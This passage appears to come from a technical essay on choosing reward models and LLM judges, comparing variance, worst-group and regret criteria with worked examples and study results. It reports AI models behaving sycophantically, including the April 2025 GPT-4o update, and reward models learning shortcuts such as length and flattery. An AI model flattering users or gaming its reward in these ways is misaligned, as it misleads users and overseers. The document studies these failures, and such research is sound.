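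RMGAP doesn't directly test agreement with human raters. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random 20% of the instances. DeepSeek-V3.2 was both a reviewer and one of the judges under test. The paraphrase filter required only moderate similarity to the original, so some paraphrases may have changed the request slightly, and a different ranking could then be correct.

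### Repeating the same score

A grader that gives the same score when asked the same question again shows the weakest kind of stability. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open-weight judges score 300 answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average error (points) | Average overrating (points) |
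|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 | 9.5 |

The more consistent judge had the larger errors. On mathematics, Llama's scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the human scores, compared with 0.51 for Qwen. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain this, because their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. The 300 answers are too few to tell which judge has the higher overall correlation, but the difference in average error is clear.

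Both judges are old, and all the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, so we can infer little about current judges from the accuracy figures. The lesson about consistency still applies, because a developer can make almost any judge repeat its scores by turning off random sampling, which doesn't make those scores correct.

### An accuracy floor

The variance criterion is easiest to defend when it is used only among graders that are already good enough. A developer sets a minimum mean accuracy, discards every candidate below it and picks the one with the lowest variance from the rest. Ye and colleagues used a similar cutoff when they estimated r₀ by dividing the spread in accuracy between models by the spread in V. They included only models within 10 points of the most accurate one, because very bad models would distort the ratio.

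The same precaution matters in the company's table. For A, B and D, dividing the standard deviation of the graders' means by the standard deviation of their variances gives a β of about 0.025, which makes D the choice. Including the length rule, a useless candidate, raises β to about 0.19 and changes the choice to B.

With a floor, the company doesn't need β. It has to decide how many points of average agreement it would give up for stability, which people without statistical training can discuss. If it would give up 2 points, the floor is 76 and it chooses D. If it would give up 3 points or more, it chooses B, and the length rule is excluded unless the company would give up 23 points.

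A floor does not prevent levelling down. The damaged version of B has a mean of 72, so it qualifies under a 10-point allowance and then beats the original because its variance is zero. The company can prevent this by first removing any grader that another candidate matches or beats in every environment. That check also protects a grader that reaches every ceiling, because no other candidate can beat it in any environment. The check can't detect an error that the raters in every environment share.

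Zhou and Li's four domains can serve as environments that differ in their prompts, and the results show how much the extra check matters. Of all 24 graders, Llama 3.1 8B has the pair accuracy that varies least across the domains when it ranks all four responses, with a variance of 0.1. But its accuracy is 50.1%, about the same as random guessing.

An accuracy floor 10 points below the best grader excludes it, leaving InternLM2-7B-Reward with the lowest variance, at 1.1. InternLM2 is a better choice but still a poor one, because it is 5 to 10 points less accurate than the Skywork model in all four domains.

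If we remove every grader that another beats in every category, only the Skywork model and the Qwen3-235B judge that ranks all four responses remain. Skywork is better on chat, writing and safety, and Qwen is better on reasoning. Their means differ by 0.2 points, but Qwen is better by the variance criterion, with a variance of 6 against Skywork's 11. However, Qwen kept its ranking across paraphrases only 16% of the time, so a developer whose users phrase the same request in many ways would have good reason to choose Skywork.

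## Choosing by the worst-served group, and by regret

The worst-group criterion ranks candidates by their agreement in the environment where it is lowest. It avoids the main weakness of the variance criterion, because making a grader worse on some prompts can lower its variance but can't raise its lowest agreement. In the company's table, the lowest figures are 72 for B, 68 for D, 60 for A and 55 for the length rule. B therefore ranks first and the length rule, which is the control grader, ranks last. The company doesn't have to set a penalty weight.

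### What the lowest figure guarantees

Suppose a share w_e of future comparisons comes from environment e, where a grader's agreement is a_e. The grader's overall agreement is the average of these figures, weighted by the shares. Every a_e is at least as high as the lowest one, a_min, and the shares add up to 1, so

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_m a_m ≥ a_min × (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_m) = a_min.

The company can therefore expect at least 72% agreement from B in any mix of the four environments, compared with 68% from D and 60% from A. It can't promise more without knowing something about the mix, because every comparison might come from the worst environment.

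The proof works for any measure that is an average over comparisons, including training loss. It fails, for example, for the area under the ROC curve. With that measure, pooling two environments also compares scores from one with scores from the other, so the pooled figure can be lower than the figure for either environment.

The guarantee covers only changes in the mix of environments. In the earlier extrapolation, raters who differed from the panel twice as much as ordinary users do would agree with B on only 68% of specialist prompts. Agreement can also fall below 72% if the mix of prompts within an environment changes. For example, if B agrees with ordinary users on 80% of comparisons about tax and 64% about medication, it averages 72% only when the two subjects are equally common.

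### From image classifiers to preference training

The criterion comes from a training method called group distributionally robust optimization, which minimises the highest average loss among a set of predefined groups. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that the method fails on large neural networks that are free to fit every training example. Training loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves the method almost nothing to improve, and the network's weaknesses appear only on new examples. With a stronger penalty on large weights, or with training stopped early, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks. Choosing among finished graders carries the same risk, because a grader may look good with every group whose labels it was trained on. The table should therefore contain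 only labels that no candidate has trained on.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to preference training. They used GPT-4 to imitate two groups of users with different tastes, trained a single reward model on the combined data, and varied the groups' sizes. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority (%) | Accuracy, minority (%) | Average weighted by group size (%) |
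|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 68.5 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 68.9 |

As the minority shrinks to one user in eleven, accuracy for that group falls 28 points, to worse than random guessing. The weighted average ends up slightly higher, so a developer who watched only that figure would miss the drop.

Their remedy groups raters by their choices, so nobody has to say which group a rater belongs to. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that makes that rater's choices most probable. It then retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In their test with two simulated groups, every rater was in the right group after four rounds. The language model then trains on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

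On one pair of groups, the resulting model's answers beat the starting model's in 57.5% of comparisons for the majority group and 60.0% for the minority. With a single reward model trained on 10:1 data, the win rates were 55.1% and 45.1%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons on only 50 prompts, so the minority's gain of 14.9 points is more convincing than the majority's gain of 2.4.

Identifying the worst-off group is harder with rewards than with agreement. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, point out that Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the overall level of each group's rewards, so one group could look worse off only because the other's reward model scores everything higher. They avoid this by restricting the form of the reward function. The company's table measures agreement as a percentage, so it doesn't have this problem.

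Mukherjee and colleagues also found that MaxMin-RLHF serves a minority group poorly when that group supplies too few labels. In their replication, the minority's results came near the majority's only when the minority made up about 20% of the data. This is because each group's reward model learns only from that group's labels, and its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. Their own method learns shared features from all the labels and fits only the weights on those features separately for each group, which raised win rates by up to 20%. *MPO* (2025) adds that MaxMin-RLHF can be unstable in training and that training several reward models is expensive.

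In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) train the language model directly on preferences and give each group a weight. After each step, the method multiplies a group's weight by e^(ηL), where L is the group's loss and η sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.4, with η = 1 their weights become 0.62 and 0.38, so the group with the higher loss has more influence on the next step.

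Ramesh and colleagues tested this method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The method raised accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. But their prompts name the country, so the model can learn a different answer for each, which a standard grader can't do because it isn't given that information. They acknowledge that protecting the worst group may be too conservative and can lower average performance. They also found no significant advantage when groups were similar in size and difficulty.

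### Averaging over the worst-served fraction

A softer rule averages agreement over the worst-served fraction of environments or individual raters. The corresponding measure in finance is conditional value at risk. Horwitz and colleagues include it in a family of risk measures that a developer could apply to groups of annotators. Their main analysis instead applies these measures to the competing responses a model's answer has to beat. Their finding that robustness didn't significantly reduce the win rate is therefore weak evidence about protecting raters.

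In the company's table, the average of each grader's two lowest figures is 73 for B, 71 for D and 69 for A. Over the three lowest, A, B and D tie at 74, and over all four, A leads again. B therefore ranks first when the fraction of lowest figures being averaged is below three quarters, A ranks first when it is above, and D never ranks first alone.

This rule also gives a guarantee, because the average over the worst half is the lowest agreement the grader can have in any mix where no environment supplies more than half the comparisons. If the company is sure that ordinary users' specialist questions will make up less than half the comparisons, B's guarantee rises from 72% to 73%.

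Applying the rule to individual raters removes the need to define groups, although some raters will be in the lowest fraction by chance. Zou and colleagues note that group-robust training depends on knowing who belongs to which group. Their own formula gives more weight to low ratings and does not need that knowledge, but it selects responses rather than graders.

### A reward model trained on its hardest examples

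In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) trained a reward model against the worst-case reweighting of individual examples rather than of rater groups. In each training batch, the method moves weight from examples that are easy for the model to those that are hard for it. The radius is the largest share of the total weight that can move, so a radius of 0.2 allows 20%. They trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over five runs.

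| Radius | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 0.6 | 82.3 | 33.6 | 58.2 | 50.5 | 56.2 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

The largest average gain is 0.6 points, at a radius of 0.2. That is about one standard error, and it comes almost entirely from reasoning. At a radius of 0.4, the average is 11 points below ordinary training, and at 1.0 it is worse than guessing. The runs also become less consistent, with the standard error rising from 0.4 to 8.7 points.

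The ordinary model scores lowest on Chat Hard, and robust training lowered that score at every radius. Someone applying the worst-group criterion to these four columns would therefore choose the model without robust training. The method protects against reweighted training examples and uses no information about the four categories, so a developer can't assume that a "robust" reward model will score higher on its worst group.

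Larger radii worked better when Mandal and colleagues used direct preference optimization. On MT-Bench, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at a radius of 0.4 and was still 62.5% at 1.0. On a second unfamiliar dataset, accuracy peaked at a radius of 0.8 and fell below the level of ordinary training at larger radii.

The reward models probably collapsed because of label noise. At a radius of 1.0, all the weight in a batch can go to the example with the highest loss. Raters make mistakes and disagree, so that example may be one where the model is right and the label is wrong. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) cites other researchers' work in which training for the worst group did much worse than ordinary training on some datasets, possibly because worst-group training is sensitive to outliers.

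### Measuring the shortfall from a ceiling

The same problem can affect the choice among finished graders. A grader may have its lowest agreement in an environment because it grades badly there, or because the raters disagree so much that no grader could do well. Regret, which is the ceiling minus the grader's agreement, distinguishes the two cases. If the ceilings in the company's four environments are 92, 86, 80 and 74, the regrets in percentage points are as follows.

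| Grader | Panel, everyday (ceiling 92) | Panel, specialist (86) | Users, everyday (80) | Users, specialist (74) | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 14 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| C (length rule) | 37 | 31 | 25 | 19 | 37 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** |

D has the smallest maximum regret, so we would choose it by that criterion. We chose B by the worst-group criterion because it scores 4 points higher than D on ordinary users' specialist prompts, where raters are noisiest. But B scores 8 points lower than D on the panel's everyday prompts, where raters are least noisy.

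*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example of how minimizing worst-case loss can give too much weight to a noisy source in this way. One source always produces 0.1. Another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. A learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate of both means, and its loss is the average squared error.

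| Estimate | Loss, constant source | Loss, random source | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Any estimate has a loss of at least 0.25 on the random source, which makes that source the worst case for both estimates. Minimising the worst loss therefore selects 0.6. Compared with 0.3, its loss is 0.03 lower on the random source and 0.21 higher on the constant one. Regret is the loss minus the smaller loss in the same column, and minimising the worst regret selects 0.3.

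Hastings and colleagues explain why subtracting the best attainable loss works for squared error. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the true average label, plus label noise, which the learner can't change and which differs between groups. Subtraction cancels the noise, leaving only how much further the prediction is from the true average label than the best available prediction is.

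Agreement works similarly. If a majority share p of raters prefer one response, a grader that picks it agrees with p of the raters, and a grader that picks the other response agrees with 1 − p. Picking the minority's response therefore lowers agreement by 2p − 1, which is 90 percentage points when 95% of raters are on one side but only 10 when 55% are. Regret adds up these losses, so mistakes on close calls add little to it.

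Equal regret can still mean different error rates. If raters split in the same proportion on every item within an environment, D's regret of 6 means it contradicts the majority on about 7% of the panel's everyday prompts and 12.5% of ordinary users' specialist prompts.

Worst regret across the tested environments also bounds the regret on any mix of them. The ceiling for a mix can't exceed the weighted average of the separate ceilings, so D is never more than 6 points below the mix's ceiling. In *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (2024), Mo, Tang and colleagues extend this guarantee to unseen groups that resemble the observed ones. They treat the observed groups as a sample from a larger population of groups, which requires far more than four observed groups.

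Zero regret may be impossible when groups conflict. In the coin-toss example, each group has a ceiling of 100, but a grader that can't tell the groups apart averages at most 85, so its worst regret is at least 15.

Regret can also make the worse choice, as Agarwal and Zhang show in another example. Restated as agreement, three graders score as follows in two environments:

| Grader | First environment | Second environment | Worst regret against the best candidate |
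|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| G | 50 | 10 | **50** |
| H | 49 | 60 | 51 |

Regret selects G, which is 1 point better than H in the first environment and 50 points worse in the second. The worst-group criterion selects H, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. Regret selects G because F performs far better than both G and H in the first environment. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this could happen in practice when the best performer in an environment has overfitted to it.

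So far, regret methods have been tested only for training models, and only outside preference learning. Regret training requires fitting a separate best model for each group, which is slow with many groups. Hastings and colleagues developed a faster method with the same aim and report comparable performance on synthetic data and a collection of celebrity photographs. Mo and colleagues report good results in simulations and on kidney-transplant records from hundreds of centres. These results support the general idea, but neither study tested whether using regret to choose graders leads to better choices.

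### Estimating the ceiling

The obvious way to estimate a ceiling is to measure how often two raters agree with each other, but this can badly underestimate it. Suppose each rater in a group sides with the group's majority with probability 0.74 on every item. Two raters agree if both side with the majority or both side against it, which happens with probability

0.74² + 0.26² = 0.615.

A grader that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen rater 74% of the time, which is the highest rate any grader can reach. This is higher than the 61.5% agreement between two raters because only one of the two verdicts being compared is noisy.

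If two raters agree at rate P, the ceiling under this assumption is (1 + √(2P − 1)) / 2. Without the assumption, the ceiling can be lower. For example, the same 61.5% could arise if raters were unanimous on 23% of items and evenly split on the rest. The best grader would then match 23% plus half of 77%, which is 61.5%. In general, the ceiling lies between P and the value of the formula.

The candidates' scores can narrow that range. B agrees with ordinary users on 72% of specialist prompts, so the ceiling there can't be much below 72%, allowing for sampling error. If it lies between 72% and 74%, the worst regret is between 12 and 14 points for A, 14 for B and 6 for D, so the company would choose D anywhere in that range.

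Collecting several ratings per item helps further, but the larger side's average share of the votes overestimates the ceiling. With three raters, the larger side always has at least two of the three votes, even if all three chose at random. In the 74% example, its average share would be about 81%. Comparing the majority of three raters with a fourth rater is a fairer test, but the two would match only 66% of the time, because three people often get the whole group's majority wrong. The true ceiling lies between the two estimates, which move closer together as the number of raters grows.

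A company that can't estimate ceilings can measure each grader's regret against the best candidate in each environment. In its table, the worst regrets become 12 for A, 12 for B, 35 for the length rule and 4 for D, so D's is still the lowest.

With this benchmark, the comparison depends on which other candidates are on the list. Suppose the company adds a narrow specialist that agrees with ordinary users on 74% of specialist prompts and does badly elsewhere. A's worst regret rises to 14 and B's stays at 12, which breaks the tie between them even though neither has changed. The benchmark can also hide a group that every candidate serves badly. If all candidates score 60 with a group whose ceiling is 90, every candidate's regret there is zero, and the company sees no reason to look for a better grader.

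### Careless and hostile raters

The worst group may be raters whose labels deserve no protection. Suppose the company adds a fifth environment in which raters click at random. Every grader has an expected agreement of 50% there, so all four candidates, including the length rule, have the same lowest figure, and the worst-group criterion can distinguish them only by chance. Choosing by regret still selects D, because the ceiling with random raters is also 50% and the new environment therefore adds no regret.

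Hostile raters are a harder problem. Suppose the fifth environment instead contains people who always reverse the panel's everyday labels, perhaps to sabotage the product. Agreement with them is 10% for A, 14% for D, 22% for B and 45% for the length rule, so the worst-group criterion now selects the length rule. Regret selects it too. Hostile raters are as predictable as honest ones, so a grader that reversed its verdicts could agree with them 92% of the time. The worst regrets are therefore 82 points for A, 78 for D, 70 for B and 47 for the length rule.

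Once hostile raters have their own column, choosing by the worst-served group gives them the same influence however few they are. In an average weighted by the number of comparisons, a handful of them would barely matter. Clustering raters by their choices could therefore be risky, because people who reverse labels in the same way would probably end up in one column.

Before using either criterion, a company should test the raters in any suspicious group on items with an indisputable answer, such as a sum or a response that answers a different question from the one asked. Someone who repeatedly fails these is careless or hostile. Raters shouldn't be excluded just for disagreeing with others, since this would also remove the minorities that the worst-group criterion is meant to protect.

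### Where the group boundaries lie

The company chose its four environments because they were the obvious ones, but it could have divided the same comparisons differently. For the last row of the following table, suppose that ordinary users' specialist prompts are half about tax and half about medication. As before, B's agreement is 80% on tax and 64% on medication. A's is 66% and 54%, and D's is 68% on both.

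| How the comparisons are divided | A's lowest | B's lowest | D's lowest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 78 | 75 | 77 | A |
| Panel and ordinary users | 69 | 73 | 71 | B |
| Everyday and specialist prompts | 72 | 74 | 74 | B or D |
| All four environments | 60 | 72 | 68 | B |
| As above, with tax and medication separate | 54 | 64 | 68 | D |

The graders' verdicts are the same in every row. A finer division gives a stronger guarantee, because it also covers changes in the mix of tax and medication questions, but it leaves fewer labels in each group. No division is neutral, and someone who wants a particular grader to win can often find one that favours it. The company should therefore choose the groups before it sees the results, and base them on differences it has reason to expect among its users.

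### Fairness and its price

The fairness argument for the worst-group criterion is that one group's gain doesn't compensate another for its loss. If grader A misjudges four in ten of the specialist questions that ordinary users ask, A's good performance with the panel doesn't help them. Chakraborty and colleagues appeal to the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which they take from Amartya Sen. Under this rule, society should maximise the lowest utility anyone has. A minority might want such a rule because, in their results, an average weighted by group size hardly reflected the minority's losses.

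Taken strictly, the rule allows any loss to better-served groups for the smallest gain to the worst-served one. A grader with 72.1% agreement in all four groups would rank above one with 72% in one group and 90% in the other three. Few people would choose the first grader if they didn't know which group they were in.

The rule also takes no account of anything above the minimum, so B ties with the damaged version of itself from the discussion of levelling down, which has 72% agreement in every environment. Hastings and colleagues describe a refinement by Diana and colleagues that breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest figures, then the third-lowest, and so on. It selects the undamaged B, whose second-lowest figure is 74%. It doesn't change the result in the previous example, because 72.1% and 72% are not tied.

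The company could limit the sacrifice with a compromise like the one Ramesh and colleagues propose for training, scoring each grader by (1 − t) × lowest + t × mean. This gives 72 + 3t for B, 68 + 9t for D and 60 + 18t for A. B scores highest if t is below two thirds, D if t is between two thirds and eight ninths, and A if t is above that. The length rule scores 55 for every t and never scores highest, so a bad choice of t does less damage than a bad penalty weight does under the variance criterion.

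Among ordinary users, B and D both score 74% on everyday prompts, and B leads by 72% to 68% on specialist ones, so B is at least as good as D for everyone who will use the grader. D does better on regret only because of the two panel columns. Fairness to the panel isn't a reason to choose D, since the panel doesn't use the product. The panel's labels may still deserve some weight if paid raters check facts that users can't judge, but the company would have to justify that separately.

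### When the rating task causes the low ceiling

Calculating regret means treating disagreement among raters as part of the environment, which no grader can change, but the company may have caused that disagreement. The ceiling for ordinary users on specialist prompts might be only 74 because the instructions were vague, because the users had thirty seconds to compare two long answers about tax, or because they were forced to choose between two equally good answers.

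A badly designed task can then hide a poor grader. Suppose clearer instructions would raise the ceiling to 90 and leave the graders' agreement roughly unchanged. Regret on ordinary users' specialist prompts would rise from 14 to 30 for A, from 6 to 22 for D and from 2 to 18 for B, and B would have the smallest worst regret. With the original ceiling, the company would have chosen D, believing it was within 6 points of the best possible result.

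This is most likely to hurt groups whose labels a company collects with the least care, for example in a language that nobody on the team speaks. Poor labels limit how well any grader can agree with these groups, so a grader can have low agreement with them and still have low regret. The worst-group criterion does show the low agreement, though not its cause.

A company can check whether the rating task caused the disagreement by asking some of the same raters to judge a sample again with more time, clearer instructions and the option of accepting both answers. If they then agree much more often, the task was the cause, and the company should collect new labels before it calculates any regret. If they still disagree, the low ceiling probably reflects real differences in what people want, so a low figure there is a poor reason to reject a grader.

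## Errors that every group of raters shares

Raters in every tested environment can make the same mistake, such as preferring a flattering response to an accurate one. Comparing environments can't reveal this shared error, because it is present in all of them.

### The argument

The concern rests on four premises:

1. Every criterion discussed so far measures agreement with raters, so a mistake that all raters make counts as the right answer in every environment.
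2. Raters in every group overvalue some features that are easy to see, such as length, confidence or flattery.
3. A grader can learn to reward such a feature, and its agreement will then be much the same with every group.
4. Groups differ in how well they can check whether a response is true, so a grader that tracks the truth agrees with some groups more than others.

If all four hold, selecting for even agreement can favour the grader that shares the raters' mistake.

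By definition, agreement between raters can't reveal errors they all share. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for language-model judges, simulates people and a judge with the same bias, and acknowledges that shared errors limit every test based on human annotations. There is little direct evidence on how much groups differ in their ability to check facts, but few people would dispute that an accountant can check a tax answer better than most taxpayers.

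### A flattering grader and a truthful one

Suppose one response in every comparison is more accurate, and half the time it is also the more flattering one. A rater with no reason to prefer either response picks each with a probability of 50%. Flattery adds 20 percentage points to a response's chance of being picked in every group of raters. Accuracy adds c points, where c is higher for raters who are better at checking accuracy.

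If c is 30 for the company's paid panel on everyday prompts, the panel picks the accurate response 100% of the time when it is also the flattering one and 60% of the time when it isn't. A grader that always picks the accurate response agrees with the panel on 80% of comparisons, the average of the two. A grader that always picks the flattering response agrees with the panel 100% of the time when that response is also accurate and 40% of the time when it isn't, which averages 70%. In general, the truthful grader agrees with the panel on (50 + c)% of comparisons, and the flattering grader agrees on 70% regardless of c.

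| Environment | c | Truthful grader | Flattering grader | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, everyday prompts | 30 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Panel, specialist prompts | 24 | 74 | 70 | 74 |
| Ordinary users, everyday prompts | 20 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Ordinary users, specialist prompts | 8 | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| **Mean** | | **70.5** | 70 | |
| **Variance** | | 65 | **0** | |
| **Lowest** | | 58 | **70** | |
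| **Worst regret** | | 12 | **10** | |

The truthful grader is right every time, and the flattering grader is right half the time. The truthful grader has the higher mean by half a point, but the flattering grader ranks higher on the worst-group criterion, on regret, and on the variance criterion for any β above 0.008. An accuracy floor doesn't rule out the flattering grader, because its mean is only half a point below the best.

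The result holds even if flattery works better on some raters than on others. If flattery added 14 points with the panel and 26 with ordinary users, the flattering grader's agreement would be 64% and 76%. Its variance would be 36 and its lowest agreement 64%, both better than the truthful grader's.

### Evidence that raters share errors

The most direct evidence concerns sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where online commenters had blamed them, then read an AI response that took either their side or the commenters'. In the other, they talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic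 responses about 9% higher in quality. The effect did not change significantly with any of the traits measured, which included demographics, personality and attitudes to AI.

That fits an error shared across groups, but about three quarters of the participants were White, and failing to find a difference between groups doesn't show that there is none. In the live conversations, the alternative to the sycophantic chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so part of the 9% may reflect a dislike of being condemned.

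*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used a milder contrast. It gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and tested how often the model ended up with the correct answer when a simulated user kept pressing for another one. The model did so 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree almost no matter what. About 200 people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They gave the most accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the least accurate one 4.47. Ratings of the least accurate version did not differ significantly from those of the version with no special instructions.

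The policy questions had no right answers, so nobody in the study preferred a response they could have known was false. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it.

Other results suggest that raters' taste for flattery has limits. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose from critical responses to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell when the responses became openly sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, well above the one third expected by chance, though almost half chose another. A grader that rewards flattery without limit would therefore disagree with ordinary raters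 on extreme examples, so a developer could detect the problem by including such examples in tests.

Raters may also be swayed by their expectations of a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people complete three tasks with a language model after reading a description of it that was accurate, too generous or too modest. The quality of the work depended on the model, not the description. But changes in people's opinion of the model were associated with whether it had met their expectations, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two scales. The coefficients for the quality of the work were −0.01 and 0.11, and neither was statistically significant.

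Those last two figures may be too low, because an automated grader scored the work and its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.30. Hiding the models' names would remove most of this bias. Some could remain if raters recognised a well-regarded model by its style, since a grader trained on their ratings could then learn to reward that style.

### Shortcuts in reward models

A feature that predicts raters' choices without making a response better is called a shortcut. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, tried to train reward models to ignore several shortcuts at once. Their method is called PRISM but has no connection with the dataset of that name. It measures features such as length, variety of vocabulary and sycophancy, which GPT-4o scores from 0 to 10, and then minimises

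−log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K ) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations between r and each feature).

K is 1 when the two responses have identical features and close to 0 when they differ greatly. The model therefore has to separate two equally long and equally flattering responses by a wider margin, which it can do only by finding some other difference. The second term penalises scores that rise or fall with a listed feature.

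The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 71.0% on RM-Bench, a test with deliberately misleading style, while the best of the 12 other reward models compared averaged 70.1%. Its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But it was right on only 46.9% of the hard items, where the worse response has the more attractive style. Ten of the 13 models did worse than guessing on those items, although all of them scored at least 80% on the easy ones.

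A model can have low correlations with the listed shortcuts and still do poorly on the hard items. RM-Bench also varies formatting, which was not on the list. The training penalty measures correlation across responses to different prompts, whereas a verdict depends on the score gap between two responses to the same prompt.

Someone also has to decide which shortcuts go on the list. Ye, Zheng and Zhang included helpfulness, even though raters are right to reward it. Leaving a shortcut off can also cause problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training towards others. If a developer corrects only for length, training is most likely to shift towards sycophancy and expressed confidence.

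### Why more graders don't solve the problem

A developer might hope that several graders would correct each other, but voting removes only the errors they make independently. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6, and no number of them is worth more than 5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured 3.51 for ten open-weight judges, and found that model family, prompt style and training seed did not simply explain the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine judges from seven model families were worth between 2.0 and 2.5.

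Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 judge on LLMBar, an adversarial set of comparisons. The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

That example is weaker evidence than it looks because majority voting makes results worse when independent judges are each right less than half the time. Independence would have lowered the five-vote figure to about 43%. Better evidence comes from all the single-model juries, where predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on a second dataset. Allowing for the correlation between votes cut these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points. Juries that mixed model families also did worse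 than independent voters would have.

Earlier work found the same problem in reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combined five reward models that differed in the random seed used for their initial training. When used to pick the best of several summaries, the ensemble chose ones that beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. But some faults remained because all five models rewarded them. After models were trained against the ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, and summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.

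Those two faults have different origins. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data, so raters had shown no preference for them, and fresh human labels would probably have exposed the problem. Raters did slightly prefer longer summaries, and the reward models exaggerated that preference, so new labels from similar raters would correct only part of the error.

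### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift.

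OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' response. It completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

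Thumbs-up ratings and A/B tests both depend largely on what users like at the time. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in an A/B test that measures their approval, whether or not its answers have improved. The flattering grader in the table has the same advantage, but here the effect occurs in a product with 500 million weekly users.

It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI published no figures and called its explanation an early assessment. The quick reversal suggests that the error was not permanent. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and thanks people who spoke up. A developer could ask the same users to judge a response again some days later, when its flattery may influence them less.

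### Reversing the cue

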